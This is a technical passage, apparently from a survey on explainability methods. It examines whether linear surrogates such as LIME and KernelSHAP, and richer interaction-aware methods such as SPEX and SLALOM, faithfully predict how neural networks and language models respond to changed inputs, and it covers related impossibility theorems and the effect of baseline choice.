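At *σ* = 0.25 the coefficient is about 0.0005, so the feature looks irrelevant. The coefficient peaks at 0.24 when *σ* = 1 and shrinks again for wider noise, so the surrogate never predicts more than a quarter of the jump at the point where it happens. At *σ* = 1 the surrogate also predicts that increasing the feature by 0.9 raises the output by 0.22, when the output doesn't change, and that increasing it by 10 raises the output by 2.4, when the actual rise is 1.

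Some curves turn round, so that small and large changes have opposite effects. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, describe a team in which each person adds 1 to a payoff and each pair of people subtracts *p*, because they may fail to cooperate. Nobody can do the task alone. A team of *s* people therefore earns nothing if *s* is 0 or 1, and otherwise earns

*s* − *p* · *s*(*s* − 1)/2.

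With *p* = 0.2, a team of eight has a payoff of 2.4. Removing two people raises the payoff to 3, but removing six lowers it to 1.8. A surrogate with one slope for headcount will get the direction of at least one of these effects wrong.

The same example also shows how curvature turns into interaction. If each person in a team of eleven is a feature that is present or absent, the payoff still depends only on headcount, but one person's effect now depends on how many others are present. A second person raises the payoff by 1.8, a third by 0.6, and an eleventh lowers it by 1. KernelSHAP gives all eleven people the same coefficient because they are interchangeable, and the coefficients must add up to the full team's payoff minus the empty team's, which is 0 − 0, so every coefficient is zero. With uniform masks, where every subset of people is equally likely, each coefficient is about 0.009. Both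 explanations make each person's effect look negligible, but removing any one person from the full team raises the payoff from 0 to 1, and removing any five raises it to 3.

Interactions between features arise in any network that adds up its features and then applies a nonlinear function to the total. For instance, a classifier with an additive score will generally have interactions in its probabilities.

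### Interactions in the toy networks

With uniform masks, the surrogates for the toy networks AND and OR both have a coefficient of 0.5 on each feature. The surrogate for AND is −0.25 + 0.5*z*₁ + 0.5*z*₂, which differs from the network's output by 0.25 on each of the four masks. The surrogate for OR has a constant of +0.25 instead, and its errors are the same size. In both cases R², the share of the output's variance that the surrogate explains, is 2/3.

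The AND and OR networks get identical explanations, but removing one feature from the intact input lowers AND's output by 1 and leaves OR's unchanged. The surrogate predicts a fall of 0.5 for both. For XOR, the surrogate has two zero coefficients and an R² of 0, although removing either feature raises the output by 1.

A natural remedy is to make the fit more local. Suppose a kernel multiplies a mask's weight by some *ε* below 1 for each feature it removes. For the regression, this is the same as keeping each feature independently with probability *q* = 1/(1 + *ε*). The coefficient is again a difference in means, which comes to

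- *q* for AND,
- 1 − *q* for OR,
- 1 − 2*q* for XOR.

Setting *q* = 0.5 gives the uniform fit. As the kernel narrows, *q* approaches 1 and the coefficients approach 1, 0 and −1. These limiting values correctly predict the effect of changing any one feature alone, but they mispredict the joint effects of changing features together.

| | AND | OR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effect of removing one feature | −1 | 0 | +1 |
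| Prediction, uniform masks | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Prediction, very narrow kernel | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Actual effect of removing both features | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Prediction, uniform masks | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Prediction, very narrow kernel | −2 | 0 | +2 |

No choice of weights can fix both halves of the table. Tsai and colleagues measure the interaction between two features by how much the presence of one changes the effect of adding the other. For the toy networks this is

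*I* = *f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0),

or 1 for AND, −1 for OR and −2 for XOR. It is also exactly the joint effect of removing both features minus the sum of the two single effects. A linear surrogate that predicts both single effects correctly must therefore miss the joint effect by *I*, whatever kernel produced it.

R² also doesn't reliably show which predictions to trust. At *q* = 0.9, the weighted R² for AND rises to 0.95, but the predicted joint effect is −1.8 when the true effect is −1. For OR, R² falls to 0.18, although the predicted single effect of −0.1 is close to the true value of zero. OR's output varies little under this kernel, and most of that variation comes from the one mask that the linear surrogate cannot fit. Someone who used R² to screen explanations would keep the one for AND and discard the one for OR, even though both predict the single effect to within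 0.1 and miss the joint effect by 0.8.

### Why a transformer is not an additive function

The structure of language models is a reason to expect interactions. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by vectors. An attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so increasing one token's weight leaves less for the others.

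Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) based a proof on this in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. The output of an additive function of a text is a constant plus a fixed amount for each token, which may depend on the token's position. Their proof concerns transformers without positional embeddings, the extra vectors that encode each token's position.

When a text consists of one token repeated *n* times, all its tokens enter the first layer with the same vector. The average of *n* identical vectors is that same vector, so every position leaves the layer with the same result, whatever *n* is. The same holds for every later layer, so the network gives the same output for "perfect", "perfect perfect" and "perfect perfect perfect". An additive function in which "perfect" contributes 1.5 must rise by 1.5 with each repetition, so the network cannot compute it. The only additive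 functions not ruled out are constants and functions that depend only on the first token.

Real transformers do have positional embeddings, and could in principle use them to work out how long a text is. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size could not learn to undo the averaging for every possible text, but they do not prove this. The strict result also weakens if every text starts with a special marker token, as is usual for BERT, an older model often used for classification. The average then includes the marker's vector as well as *n* copies of the word's vector, so it changes with *n*, but each further copy changes it less, which is again saturation.

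They also tested trained models with positional embeddings intact. They generated texts from ten words with known weights between −1.5 and 1.5, summed the weights to get the log-odds of a positive label, and trained several networks on the result. On texts that repeated "perfect", simple fully connected networks closely followed the straight line implied by the summed weights, while the output of BERT and GPT-2 models stayed nearly constant, and adding layers did not help. This is a harsh test because the training texts averaged fifteen randomly drawn words and would almost never have repeated one word throughout.

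KernelSHAP then scored "perfect" above its true weight of 1.5 in short texts and below it in long ones. This is expected if the output stays constant as the number of copies grows, because Shapley values must divide the same total among more tokens. However, 1.5 is the weight in the rule that generated the data, which the transformers had not learned, so a different score could still describe the trained model correctly.

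### Does the proof rule out a good local fit?

Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer cannot match an additive function on all texts of all lengths. They conclude that additive explanations of transformers cannot have high fidelity, but this doesn't follow, because a local explanation only has to match the transformer on altered versions of one text. Counterfactual faithfulness requires agreement only for a stated set of interventions, and the definition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also allows some error. The proof therefore leaves open whether additive explanations can be counterfactually faithful.

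A model can be additive over an explanation method's masks without being additive over texts in general. Suppose a transformer gives every token equal attention and outputs the average of the tokens' values, where a token's value is the output it would produce alone. The same word counts for less in a longer text, so the output is not additive across texts of different lengths. But if the explanation method replaces removed words with a placeholder token, the length stays fixed at *n*, each kept word contributes exactly 1/*n* of its value, and the output is additive over the masks. A linear surrogate can then predict the effect of masking any word or combination of words without error.

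If the method deletes words instead, their attention is redistributed among the remaining words, which creates an interaction. Its size depends on how much of the text is deleted. In a text of *n* tokens, the correct individual effects of *k* deletions add up to (*n* − *k*)/(*n* − 1) of the true joint effect. For ten deletions, this is 91% in a text of 100 tokens, which many users would accept, but only 36% in a text of fifteen.

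Real attention is unequal and depends on context, so trained models may behave much worse than this. The proof is a good reason to check for interactions, but only measurements on the text in question can show how large they are.

### SLALOM: two scores for each token

Leemann and colleagues propose a surrogate that does its own averaging. SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model) gives each token *t* a value *v*(*t*) and an importance *s*(*t*), and predicts the log-odds

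*F* = Σ *α*ᵢ *v*(*t*ᵢ), where *α*ᵢ = exp(*s*(*t*ᵢ)) / Σ exp(*s*(*t*ⱼ)).

A token's value is the output it would give on its own, and its importance determines how much weight it takes from other tokens. In one film review, "the" had a positive value but very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. Repeating a token leaves the prediction unchanged, as in the proof.

Deleting token *i* changes SLALOM's output by

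*α*ᵢ (*F* − *v*(*t*ᵢ)) / (1 − *α*ᵢ),

so the direction of the effect depends on whether the token's value is above or below the current average. Take a word with a value of 1 and one other word of equal importance. If the other word has a value of 3, the output is 2, and deleting the first word raises it to 3. If the other word has a value of −3, the output is −1, and the same deletion lowers it to −3. A fixed additive score for the word cannot produce both effects.

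To test fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from a text, used each explanation to predict the change in the model's output, and measured the mean squared error. SLALOM's error was up to 70% lower than that of its closest competitor, LRP, which traces the output backwards through the network's layers. LIME, KernelSHAP and LRP had similar errors. A 70% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by about 45%, which is still a large gain. Part of the gain may arise because the researchers fitted this version of SLALOM to texts with a limited number of random deletions, the same kind of change they tested, while LIME's standard sampling also includes texts that have lost nearly all their words.

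The advantage disappeared in a deletion benchmark, which depends only on how an explanation ranks the tokens. On film reviews, SLALOM and KernelSHAP both averaged 0.032 over three models (lower is better), against 0.041 for LRP and 0.094 for LIME. LIME's average was poor almost entirely because of GPT-2, and on BERT it matched the best score. A linear surrogate can thus find the tokens that matter most and still mispredict how much the output will change. SLALOM also assumes a particular kind of network, and its designers advise against using it for models that capture a linear relationship.

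### ContextCite: a linear fit to missing sentences

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that linear surrogates can work on language models. Its method explains which parts of a supplied text led a model to write a particular statement, usually treating each sentence as a feature. It deletes a random subset of the features, half of them on average, and records the probability that the model would still produce the same statement. After repeating this 32 to 256 times, it fits a linear surrogate with the Lasso.

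The surrogate predicts log-odds because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. This choice can remove an interaction. Suppose two sentences each add 4 to a statement's log-odds, which are 6 when both are present. Their effects on the log-odds are exactly additive. But deleting one sentence lowers the probability by only 0.12, from 0.998 to 0.881, while deleting both lowers it by 0.88, to 0.119. The probability behaves much like an OR of the two sentences, since either one is enough to keep it high. An explanation therefore has to state whether its effects are changes in log-odds or in probability.

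Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from an article of 98 sentences. The surrogate, fitted to only 32 altered versions of the article, attributed the answer mainly to two sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted the surrogate's predictions against the model's log-odds, the points formed four clusters, one for each combination of the two sentences being present or absent. Deleting both sentences had an effect close to the sum of the effects of deleting each one, so in this example the transformer behaved as a linear surrogate requires.

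They then ran two tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets of questions and news summaries. One test deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the statement's log-probability fell. The other deleted random sets of sentences and compared the predicted ranking of the outcomes with the real one. With just 32 altered texts, ContextCite matched or beat four alternatives, including attention weights and deleting one sentence at a time.

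Both tests remove several sentences at once, except for the single-sentence version of the deletion test, and neither checks whether the predicted size of an effect is right. A surrogate whose coefficients were all double their correct size would get the same scores. The random deletions also remove about half the text, as in the fit, so good results there are weak evidence about the effect of removing one sentence from an intact text. *TracLLM* (2025), which proposes a rival method, treats ContextCite as a version of LIME with uniform weights and finds that it performs sub-optimally at tracing outputs back through long texts.

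#### Repeated information

Duplicate passages are a realistic version of OR. Search tools often give a language model several passages that state the same fact, and any one of them may be enough. When either of two copies is enough, deleting one changes nothing, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both a score of zero, while a uniform linear fit gives each half the joint effect. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests attribution methods by adding near-duplicates of retrieved passages to prompts and checking whether the score splits across the copies or stays on one. It reports that methods based on individual contributions fail in this setting for structural reasons, whatever the model.

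The second copy of the information may also be in the model's weights. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) finds that a passage's attribution scores change depending on whether the model could have drawn the same information from its weights. A supporting passage can therefore score low. A coefficient near zero may be correct in this case, since deleting the passage would not change the answer. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the passage doesn't support the answer, or that the model would not use it if the information were missing from its weights.

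### Adding interaction terms

Adding one term, the product *z*₁*z*₂, lets the surrogate represent each toy network exactly: AND is *z*₁*z*₂, OR is *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁*z*₂ and XOR is *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 2*z*₁*z*₂. This is harder with many features because there are so many possible terms. An input with 100 features has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

Faith-Shap, the method of Tsai and colleagues, keeps every term up to a chosen order and fits them by regression with KernelSHAP's weights, so the order-one version gives ordinary Shapley values. For the team of eleven with *p* = 0.2, the order-two version gives each person about 0.95 and each pair about −0.19. Removing one person takes away 0.95 but removes ten pairs worth −1.91 in total, so the surrogate predicts a rise of just under 1, close to the true rise of 1. For removing five people, it predicts a rise of about 2.9, against a true rise of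 3. The linear version predicted zero for both. The order-two version still misses the threshold, since it gives a lone worker a payoff of 0.95 when the true payoff is 0.

Not all interaction scores can be used for prediction in this way. The Shapley-Taylor index gives every person and every pair a score of zero in the same example. It assigns each person the payoff they earn alone, which is zero, and divides the rest of the full team's payoff, also zero, among the pairs.

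#### Finding the few interactions that matter

Fitting every term becomes impractical beyond a few dozen features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a few interactions, mostly among five features or fewer, account for most of a language model's response to masking. It writes the output as a weighted sum of parity terms. The term for a set of features is +1 if the mask keeps an even number of them and −1 if it keeps an odd number, and its weight is called a Fourier coefficient.

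With uniform masks these terms are uncorrelated, so the R² of the best linear fit equals the single-feature terms' share of the sum of squared coefficients, excluding the constant. Besides the constant, AND has three coefficients of equal size, two for single features and one for the pair, so its R² is 2/3. XOR has only the pair's coefficient, so its R² is zero.

SPEX designs groups of masks that collapse many coefficients into one sum, so it does not have to try each set of features in turn. If one coefficient dominates a sum, shifting the masks in a known way flips the sum's sign in a pattern that identifies that coefficient's set of features. SPEX decodes the pattern with an error-correcting code like those engineers use for noisy channels, subtracts the term it found, and repeats.

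Kang and colleagues compared surrogates on 10,000 new random masks per input. The sentiment task used DistilBERT, a small classifier of film reviews, with words as features. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting. For both, they used Llama-3.2-3B and measured how likely it was to repeat its original answer. The linear column below shows a regression on uniform masks, and the next column adds all pairs of features where that was feasible.

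| Task and number of features | Linear R² | With pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | – | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | – | 0.63 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
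| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.44 | – | 0.48 |

Interactions matter most for short HotpotQA inputs, where the linear surrogate misses more than half the variance and SPEX recovers most of it. Pairwise interactions alone give much of SPEX's improvement in several rows, and slightly more in one. For long inputs, SPEX improves on the linear fit by only 0.04 to 0.12 in the rows shown, and much of the variance remains unexplained. KernelSHAP often had a negative R², which is worse than always predicting the average. Its coefficients must match the model's output exactly on the full and empty inputs, while uniformly sampled masks mostly keep about half the features.

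These scores measure fidelity on inputs that have lost about half their features. Kang and colleagues also used each surrogate to choose which features to remove from the original input to change the output most. SPEX did better than the linear methods on long inputs, and better than every other method on HotpotQA and DROP inputs with 32 to 63 features. This test is closer to the interventions users care about, although it measures how well a surrogate finds large effects and not how accurately it predicts their size.

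Their case study uses a trick version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. KernelSHAP gave strongly negative scores to words such as "pulling" and "lever" and positive scores to the words around them. SPEX gave negative individual scores to many words in the last sentence, which mentions that the reader hasn't stretched, and found a sizeable interaction among the words "you haven't yet". In a direct check, deleting that whole sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives a further reason not to pull the lever.

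#### Cheaper surrogates and newer results

SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to explain an input with 100 features. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many. It uses the fact that when a large set of features interacts, its subsets usually do too. In two tasks, when one feature was dropped from an interaction with one of the largest coefficients, the remaining set also had one of the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, learn this nested structure well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and extracts the interactions from them.

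Across four datasets, ProxySPEX's R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear Lasso fit. The linear fit levelled off as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving. This points to terms missing from the linear surrogate rather than sampling noise, which more masks would have reduced. Removing the features that ProxySPEX picked also changed the output over 20% more than removing those picked by the linear fit. Butler and colleagues warn that ProxySPEX's trees do worse when a large interaction appears without its subsets, and that the interactions it finds may then not reflect how the model works.

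ProxySPEX reports the interactions of the trees, which can differ from those of the network. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes the trees' interactions exactly and then adds a correction by estimating the interactions in whatever the trees failed to fit. Over 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The correction can also make the estimates worse, because its noise grows quickly with the size of the interaction and the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. Their benchmark measures how accurately a method estimates interaction scores, not how well those scores predict the effect of an intervention.

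*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) compares linear surrogates with ones that can represent pairwise interactions. Its features are whole tasks that influence a model rather than parts of an input. The surrogates that could represent interactions correlated 25% better than the linear ones with the effects of leaving out one task at a time. Interaction terms can therefore improve predictions about single changes too, because the surrogate no longer has to use the same average effect for a feature in every setting.

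Most of these measurements come from small models that researchers can run themselves. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* points out that models available only through a company's interface typically do not provide the full probabilities that such tests require. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to one such model, GPT-4o mini, by using the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False", but only in a case study of one question. The gap between linear and richer surrogates could be quite different in size in the much larger models of late 2026.

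Richer surrogates are also harder to read. Those that SPEX found averaged between 36 and 370 terms, depending on the task and input length. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), which assesses SPEX on HotpotQA, notes that researchers still find complex Boolean interactions between words or phrases difficult to interpret. Changing the surrogate can also change the explanation while barely affecting the fit. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits an additive surrogate to language models' choices and names the attribute that contributes most to each predicted choice as its driver. Switching to similar surrogates changed the main results only slightly, but one of the alternatives named a different driver noticeably more often.

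## Can a reader infer from the scores how the model would respond to a change?

People who receive an explanation often see only its scores, one number per feature, and cannot query the model. A loan applicant who sees a score of 0.5 for income may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the model's output. A positive score does not always mean that a higher income would raise the output. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for a family of methods that includes SHAP, no way of inferring the answer from the full list of scores beats guessing in the worst case.

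### Completeness and linearity

The theorem concerns methods with two properties. Write *Φ*ⱼ for the score that a method gives feature *j* at an input *x*, and *X* for a random draw from the baseline distribution. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline:

Σ *Φ*ⱼ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

Linearity is a condition on how the method treats additive functions, and is unrelated to whether a surrogate is linear. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions *f*ⱼ, a linear method gives feature *j* the score it would give if *f*ⱼ were the whole model.

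Together, these properties fix every score of an additive function. A function of one feature has only one score, so completeness determines it, and linearity carries it over to the full model:

*Φ*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − E[*f*ⱼ(*X*ⱼ)].

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. So does KernelSHAP when it has enough masks to recover the Shapley values.

### The reader's inference as a hypothesis test

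The applicant has to decide whether a small increase in income lowers or raises the model's output near the input. Any rule that turns the scores into an answer is allowed, including one that flips a coin. The rule's specificity is its probability of answering "lowers" when that is true, and its sensitivity is its probability of answering "raises" when that is true. Each is calculated for the model in the class that makes it lowest.

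Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" with probability *p* has a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *p*, which add up to 1. A rule is only worth using if its sum is higher. The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* is that, for a complete and linear method,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

for every rule, provided the class of models is moderately rich. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

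The proof changes a model's outputs away from the input until its scores take any desired values, while keeping its behaviour near the input fixed. Suppose income is rescaled so that this applicant's is 0, and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1. Between −0.1 and 0.1, one model's output rises with slope 1 and another's falls with slope −1. Both models output 0 at the input, so each model's income score is the negative of its average output over the baseline.

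Each model averages 0 over the middle tenth of the range. If both bend so that they average about −0.556 over the other nine tenths, their overall average is −0.5 and both scores are 0.5. If they instead average about +0.556 over those nine tenths, both scores are −0.5. ReLU networks can compute piecewise linear functions with either average.

The same construction works separately for each feature of an additive model, so two models with opposite local behaviour can have the same score for every feature. Any rule the applicant applies to the scores then returns "raises" with the same probability *p* for both models, so its sensitivity is at most *p* and its specificity at most 1 − *p*. The argument also applies to other questions about behaviour near the input, such as whether the output is sensitive to income at all. It requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question,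 which baselines nearly always do.

The models in this proof are additive, so interactions between features do not explain the failure. The score of 0.5 correctly measures how much the output falls on average when the applicant's income is replaced with a random draw from the baseline. But the applicant asked about a small increase in income, and an average over distant replacements contains no reliable information about the effect of that change.

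### Simple curves and trained networks

The sign of a score can also mislead for a simple curve, which cannot be changed freely in one place without changing elsewhere. The problem is therefore not limited to these models, which some might consider contrived.

For a random quadratic *f*(*x*) = *ax* + *bx*², with *a* and *b* drawn independently from a standard normal distribution and the same uniform baseline, the score is *ax* + *b*(*x*² − 1/3) and the slope is *a* + 2*bx*. At *x* = 0.5, their signs disagree with probability 0.30. At *x* = 0.1, the probability is 0.47, because the score there depends mostly on *b* and the slope mostly on *a*. At *x* = 1, where increasing either *a* or *b* raises both the score and the slope, the probability is only 0.17.

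*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* reports experiments on ordinary networks trained on tabular and image data. The experiments tested whether the scores could be used to determine in which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed near chance in almost all the tests.

Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. A plausible reason is that an image network's gradient changes so quickly that it stops being accurate within the distances tested, though the scores alone cannot confirm this. The experiments matter more for practice than the theorem does, because nobody designed these networks to make explanations fail. However, they cover only two tasks, and the result could differ for a user who wants to know the effect of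 removing a feature entirely.

### Which methods the theorem covers

LIME with local Gaussian noise falls outside the theorem because it is not complete. For *f*(*x*) = 2*x*, its coefficient is 2 at every input, whereas a complete score would be 2(*x* − E[*X*]), which changes with the input. The proof's construction would also have little effect on LIME's coefficient. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, fewer than one altered input in a million is more than 0.5 from the original, so a model would need enormous outputs beyond that distance to shift the coefficient.

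The proof also applies to the mask version of LIME if it uses a fixed baseline *b* and does not cap the number of features. Its coefficients for an additive function are then *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − *f*ⱼ(*b*ⱼ), as they are for KernelSHAP, so anyone who can change the function at the baseline alone can set each coefficient to any value, which is all the proof needs. The Gaussian version is protected because it samples close to the input, but the label "LIME" on an explanation does not show which version produced it.

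Bilodeau and colleagues cover the common version of SHAP, which draws replacements for missing features independently of the kept features. They leave open the version that conditions on the kept features.

Gradients do give the direction of the model's response if the change is small enough. If the gradient is *L*-Lipschitz and one feature changes by an amount of size *δ*, the earlier error bound of *Lδ*²/2 guarantees the right sign whenever *δ* is below 2|slope|/*L*. With a slope of 0.1 and *L* = 10, that means changes smaller than 0.02. But the reader has to know *L*, which is rarely available for a large network. A gradient of exactly zero doesn't show how the model would respond to larger changes.

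Some later methods avoid the theorem by dropping its assumptions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity. It starts from indicator functions, which are simple enough to have an uncontroversial explanation, and adds up their scores to explain a full model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a method that learns scores for the inputs and internal parts of language models, has neither property. It only compares scores with each other, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing it computes, and their sum cannot equal a difference in outputs.

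The theorem does not apply to a method that is neither complete nor linear, but this gives the method no guarantee, since one that returned random numbers would also be neither. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on ranking strongly correlated features, and describes it as complementary, since it does not depend on linearity.

### Recovering a guarantee by restricting the model

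The theorem assumes that the reader knows almost nothing about the model beyond its scores. A reader who knows that the model is simple may be able to infer more.

Günther and colleagues count an explanation as informative if it rules out at least one pattern of outputs on other inputs. They proved that, by this test, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the depth is bounded. SHAP's scores at an input depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with that input. A deep tree can fit any finite sample by putting a box around each point, small enough to avoid the points that affect the scores, so the scores rule out no pattern. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2^*K* boxes. A large enough sample can require all of them, leaving none free to produce arbitrary scores.

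This guarantee is much weaker than the applicant wants, because an explanation can be informative by ruling something out without ruling out the wrong answer to the applicant's question. Günther and colleagues themselves call the condition necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

Smoothness might seem a more natural restriction for neural networks, and it does help gradients. It does not rescue SHAP. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, construct misleading scores for Lipschitz-continuous models, whose outputs cannot change faster than a fixed rate, and for models that are differentiable as many times as anyone likes. Their simplest example has two binary features. With its free parameter set to 0.1, the model's outputs are:

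| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 (the input) | 1 |

Replacement values are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.9. Fixing feature 1 at its original value raises the average to 1, and fixing feature 2 raises it to 1.1. Feature 1 therefore contributes 0.1 when SHAP adds it first and −0.1 when SHAP adds it second, so its score, the average of the two, is 0. Feature 2 contributes 0.2 and 0, so its score is 0.1. At the input, however, switching feature 1 to 0 raises the output by 0.2, while switching feature 2 to 0 leaves it unchanged.

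This example has an interaction, and removing interactions helps if the reader has more than one score. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor with a model that predicts chronic heart disease. A 43-year-old patient's age has a SHAP value of −0.22. The doctor can plot the SHAP value of age against age for many patients. If the curve rises, the doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk if they were older.

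For an additive model, the difference between the plotted SHAP values at two ages equals the effect on the prediction of changing one age to the other, because each SHAP value is *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) minus a constant. The sign of a single score still doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the prediction.

When features interact, the plot can show the wrong direction of effect. For one patient, the SHAP values of the nearest neighbours rose with age, but increasing that patient's age while holding everything else fixed lowered the prediction. Changing age can also alter the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

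Few models are additive everywhere, but a model may be nearly additive within a group of similar patients. Günther and colleagues measure this by how much each feature's SHAP value varies among patients in the group who share the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most *ε* for each of *d* features, some additive function matches the model within the group with a mean squared error of at most *d*²*ε*. For ten features and *ε* = 0.0001, the typical error could be as large as 0.1, which is nearly half the size of the patient's score for age. The bound limits only the average error, so the error for a particular change to a particular patient could be larger.

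They propose publishing explanations with a card that states which readings are valid. For the heart model, they change the age of each patient in a region defined by the 50 nearest neighbours of the patient being explained, run the model again, and plot the largest and smallest changes in prediction alongside the SHAP values. If these limits are far apart, the doctor should not use the plot to predict the effect of age. The protection comes from the extra model runs, which measure counterfactual effects directly, but only for the patients and ages that the provider tried.

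### Recovering a guarantee by changing the question

Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is close to zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) asked when this is safe, which is an easier question than the applicant's.

A reader cannot infer this from the scores as they are usually computed. In one model built on data that lie on a ring, feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero at every data point, although the output clearly depends on it. SHAP mixes feature values from different data points, which produces inputs off the ring, and the model's outputs for those inputs cancel the feature's score on the ring.

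Computing the scores off the ring as well solves this problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as the set of all combinations of feature values that occur separately in the data. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout this set exactly when the model ignores the feature there. A small average over the set also limits how much the prediction can depend on the feature. In practice, the user shuffles each column of the data table independently before running KernelSHAP. The guarantee holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values badly.

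This result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which concerns scores at one input. Scores of zero everywhere justify removing a feature, although a zero at one input shows nothing about it. The result doesn't answer the applicant's question, because it gives no basis for predicting the direction or size of a feature's effect.

United States law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and lenders typically choose these with methods such as SHAP or LIME. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) replace the scores from these methods with one that addresses a question close to the applicant's. They score a feature by the proportion of feasible changes to it that would get the person approved, taking into account any knock-on changes to other features. They find this proportion by listing or sampling the changes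 and running the model on each one.

In one of their examples, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or to none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it. The proportion can represent the effect of the loans, which no single slope could, but it doesn't show which reductions work.

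They also examined a person whom a model trained on real credit data had turned down. Of the four features with the largest SHAP scores, some, such as age, were ones the person could not change, and no change to the others would have led to approval. Only two features, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have led to approval if changed on their own, and neither was among the four.

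To answer the question directly, a reader has to query the model, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough for their two tasks. Because the responsiveness score measures the effect of changing one feature at a time, scores of zero for every feature don't show whether the model would reject the person whatever they do or approve them if they changed two or more features together.

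## Does it matter which altered inputs the explanation was fitted on?

A user who can query the model still has to choose which altered inputs to try. This means deciding what replaces a removed feature and whether correlated features may change separately. The surrogate summarises only the model's responses to the chosen inputs, so these choices determine which effects the coefficients measure.

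### What replaces a removed feature

Suppose a credit model's output rises by 0.01 for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $40,000 in a population that averages $60,000. Replacing the applicant's income with a baseline of zero lowers the output by 0.40, so the coefficient for income is 0.40. Replacing it with the population mean raises the output by 0.20, so the coefficient is −0.20. Income therefore counts in the applicant's favour under the first baseline and against them under the second. Both coefficients are correct, and because the model is linear, neither curvature nor interaction explains the difference. As Janzing and colleagues point out, asking how far a feature is responsible for an output makes sense only after specifying what the feature would have been instead.

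Another option is to resample, drawing replacement incomes from real records and averaging the outputs. For a linear model this gives the same answer as using the mean, but for a nonlinear one it may not. Suppose the output is 1 for incomes above $100,000 and 0 otherwise, and a tenth of the population earns that much. Replacing the applicant's income with the mean leaves the output at 0, so the coefficient is 0. Resampling raises the average output to 0.1, so the coefficient is −0.1.

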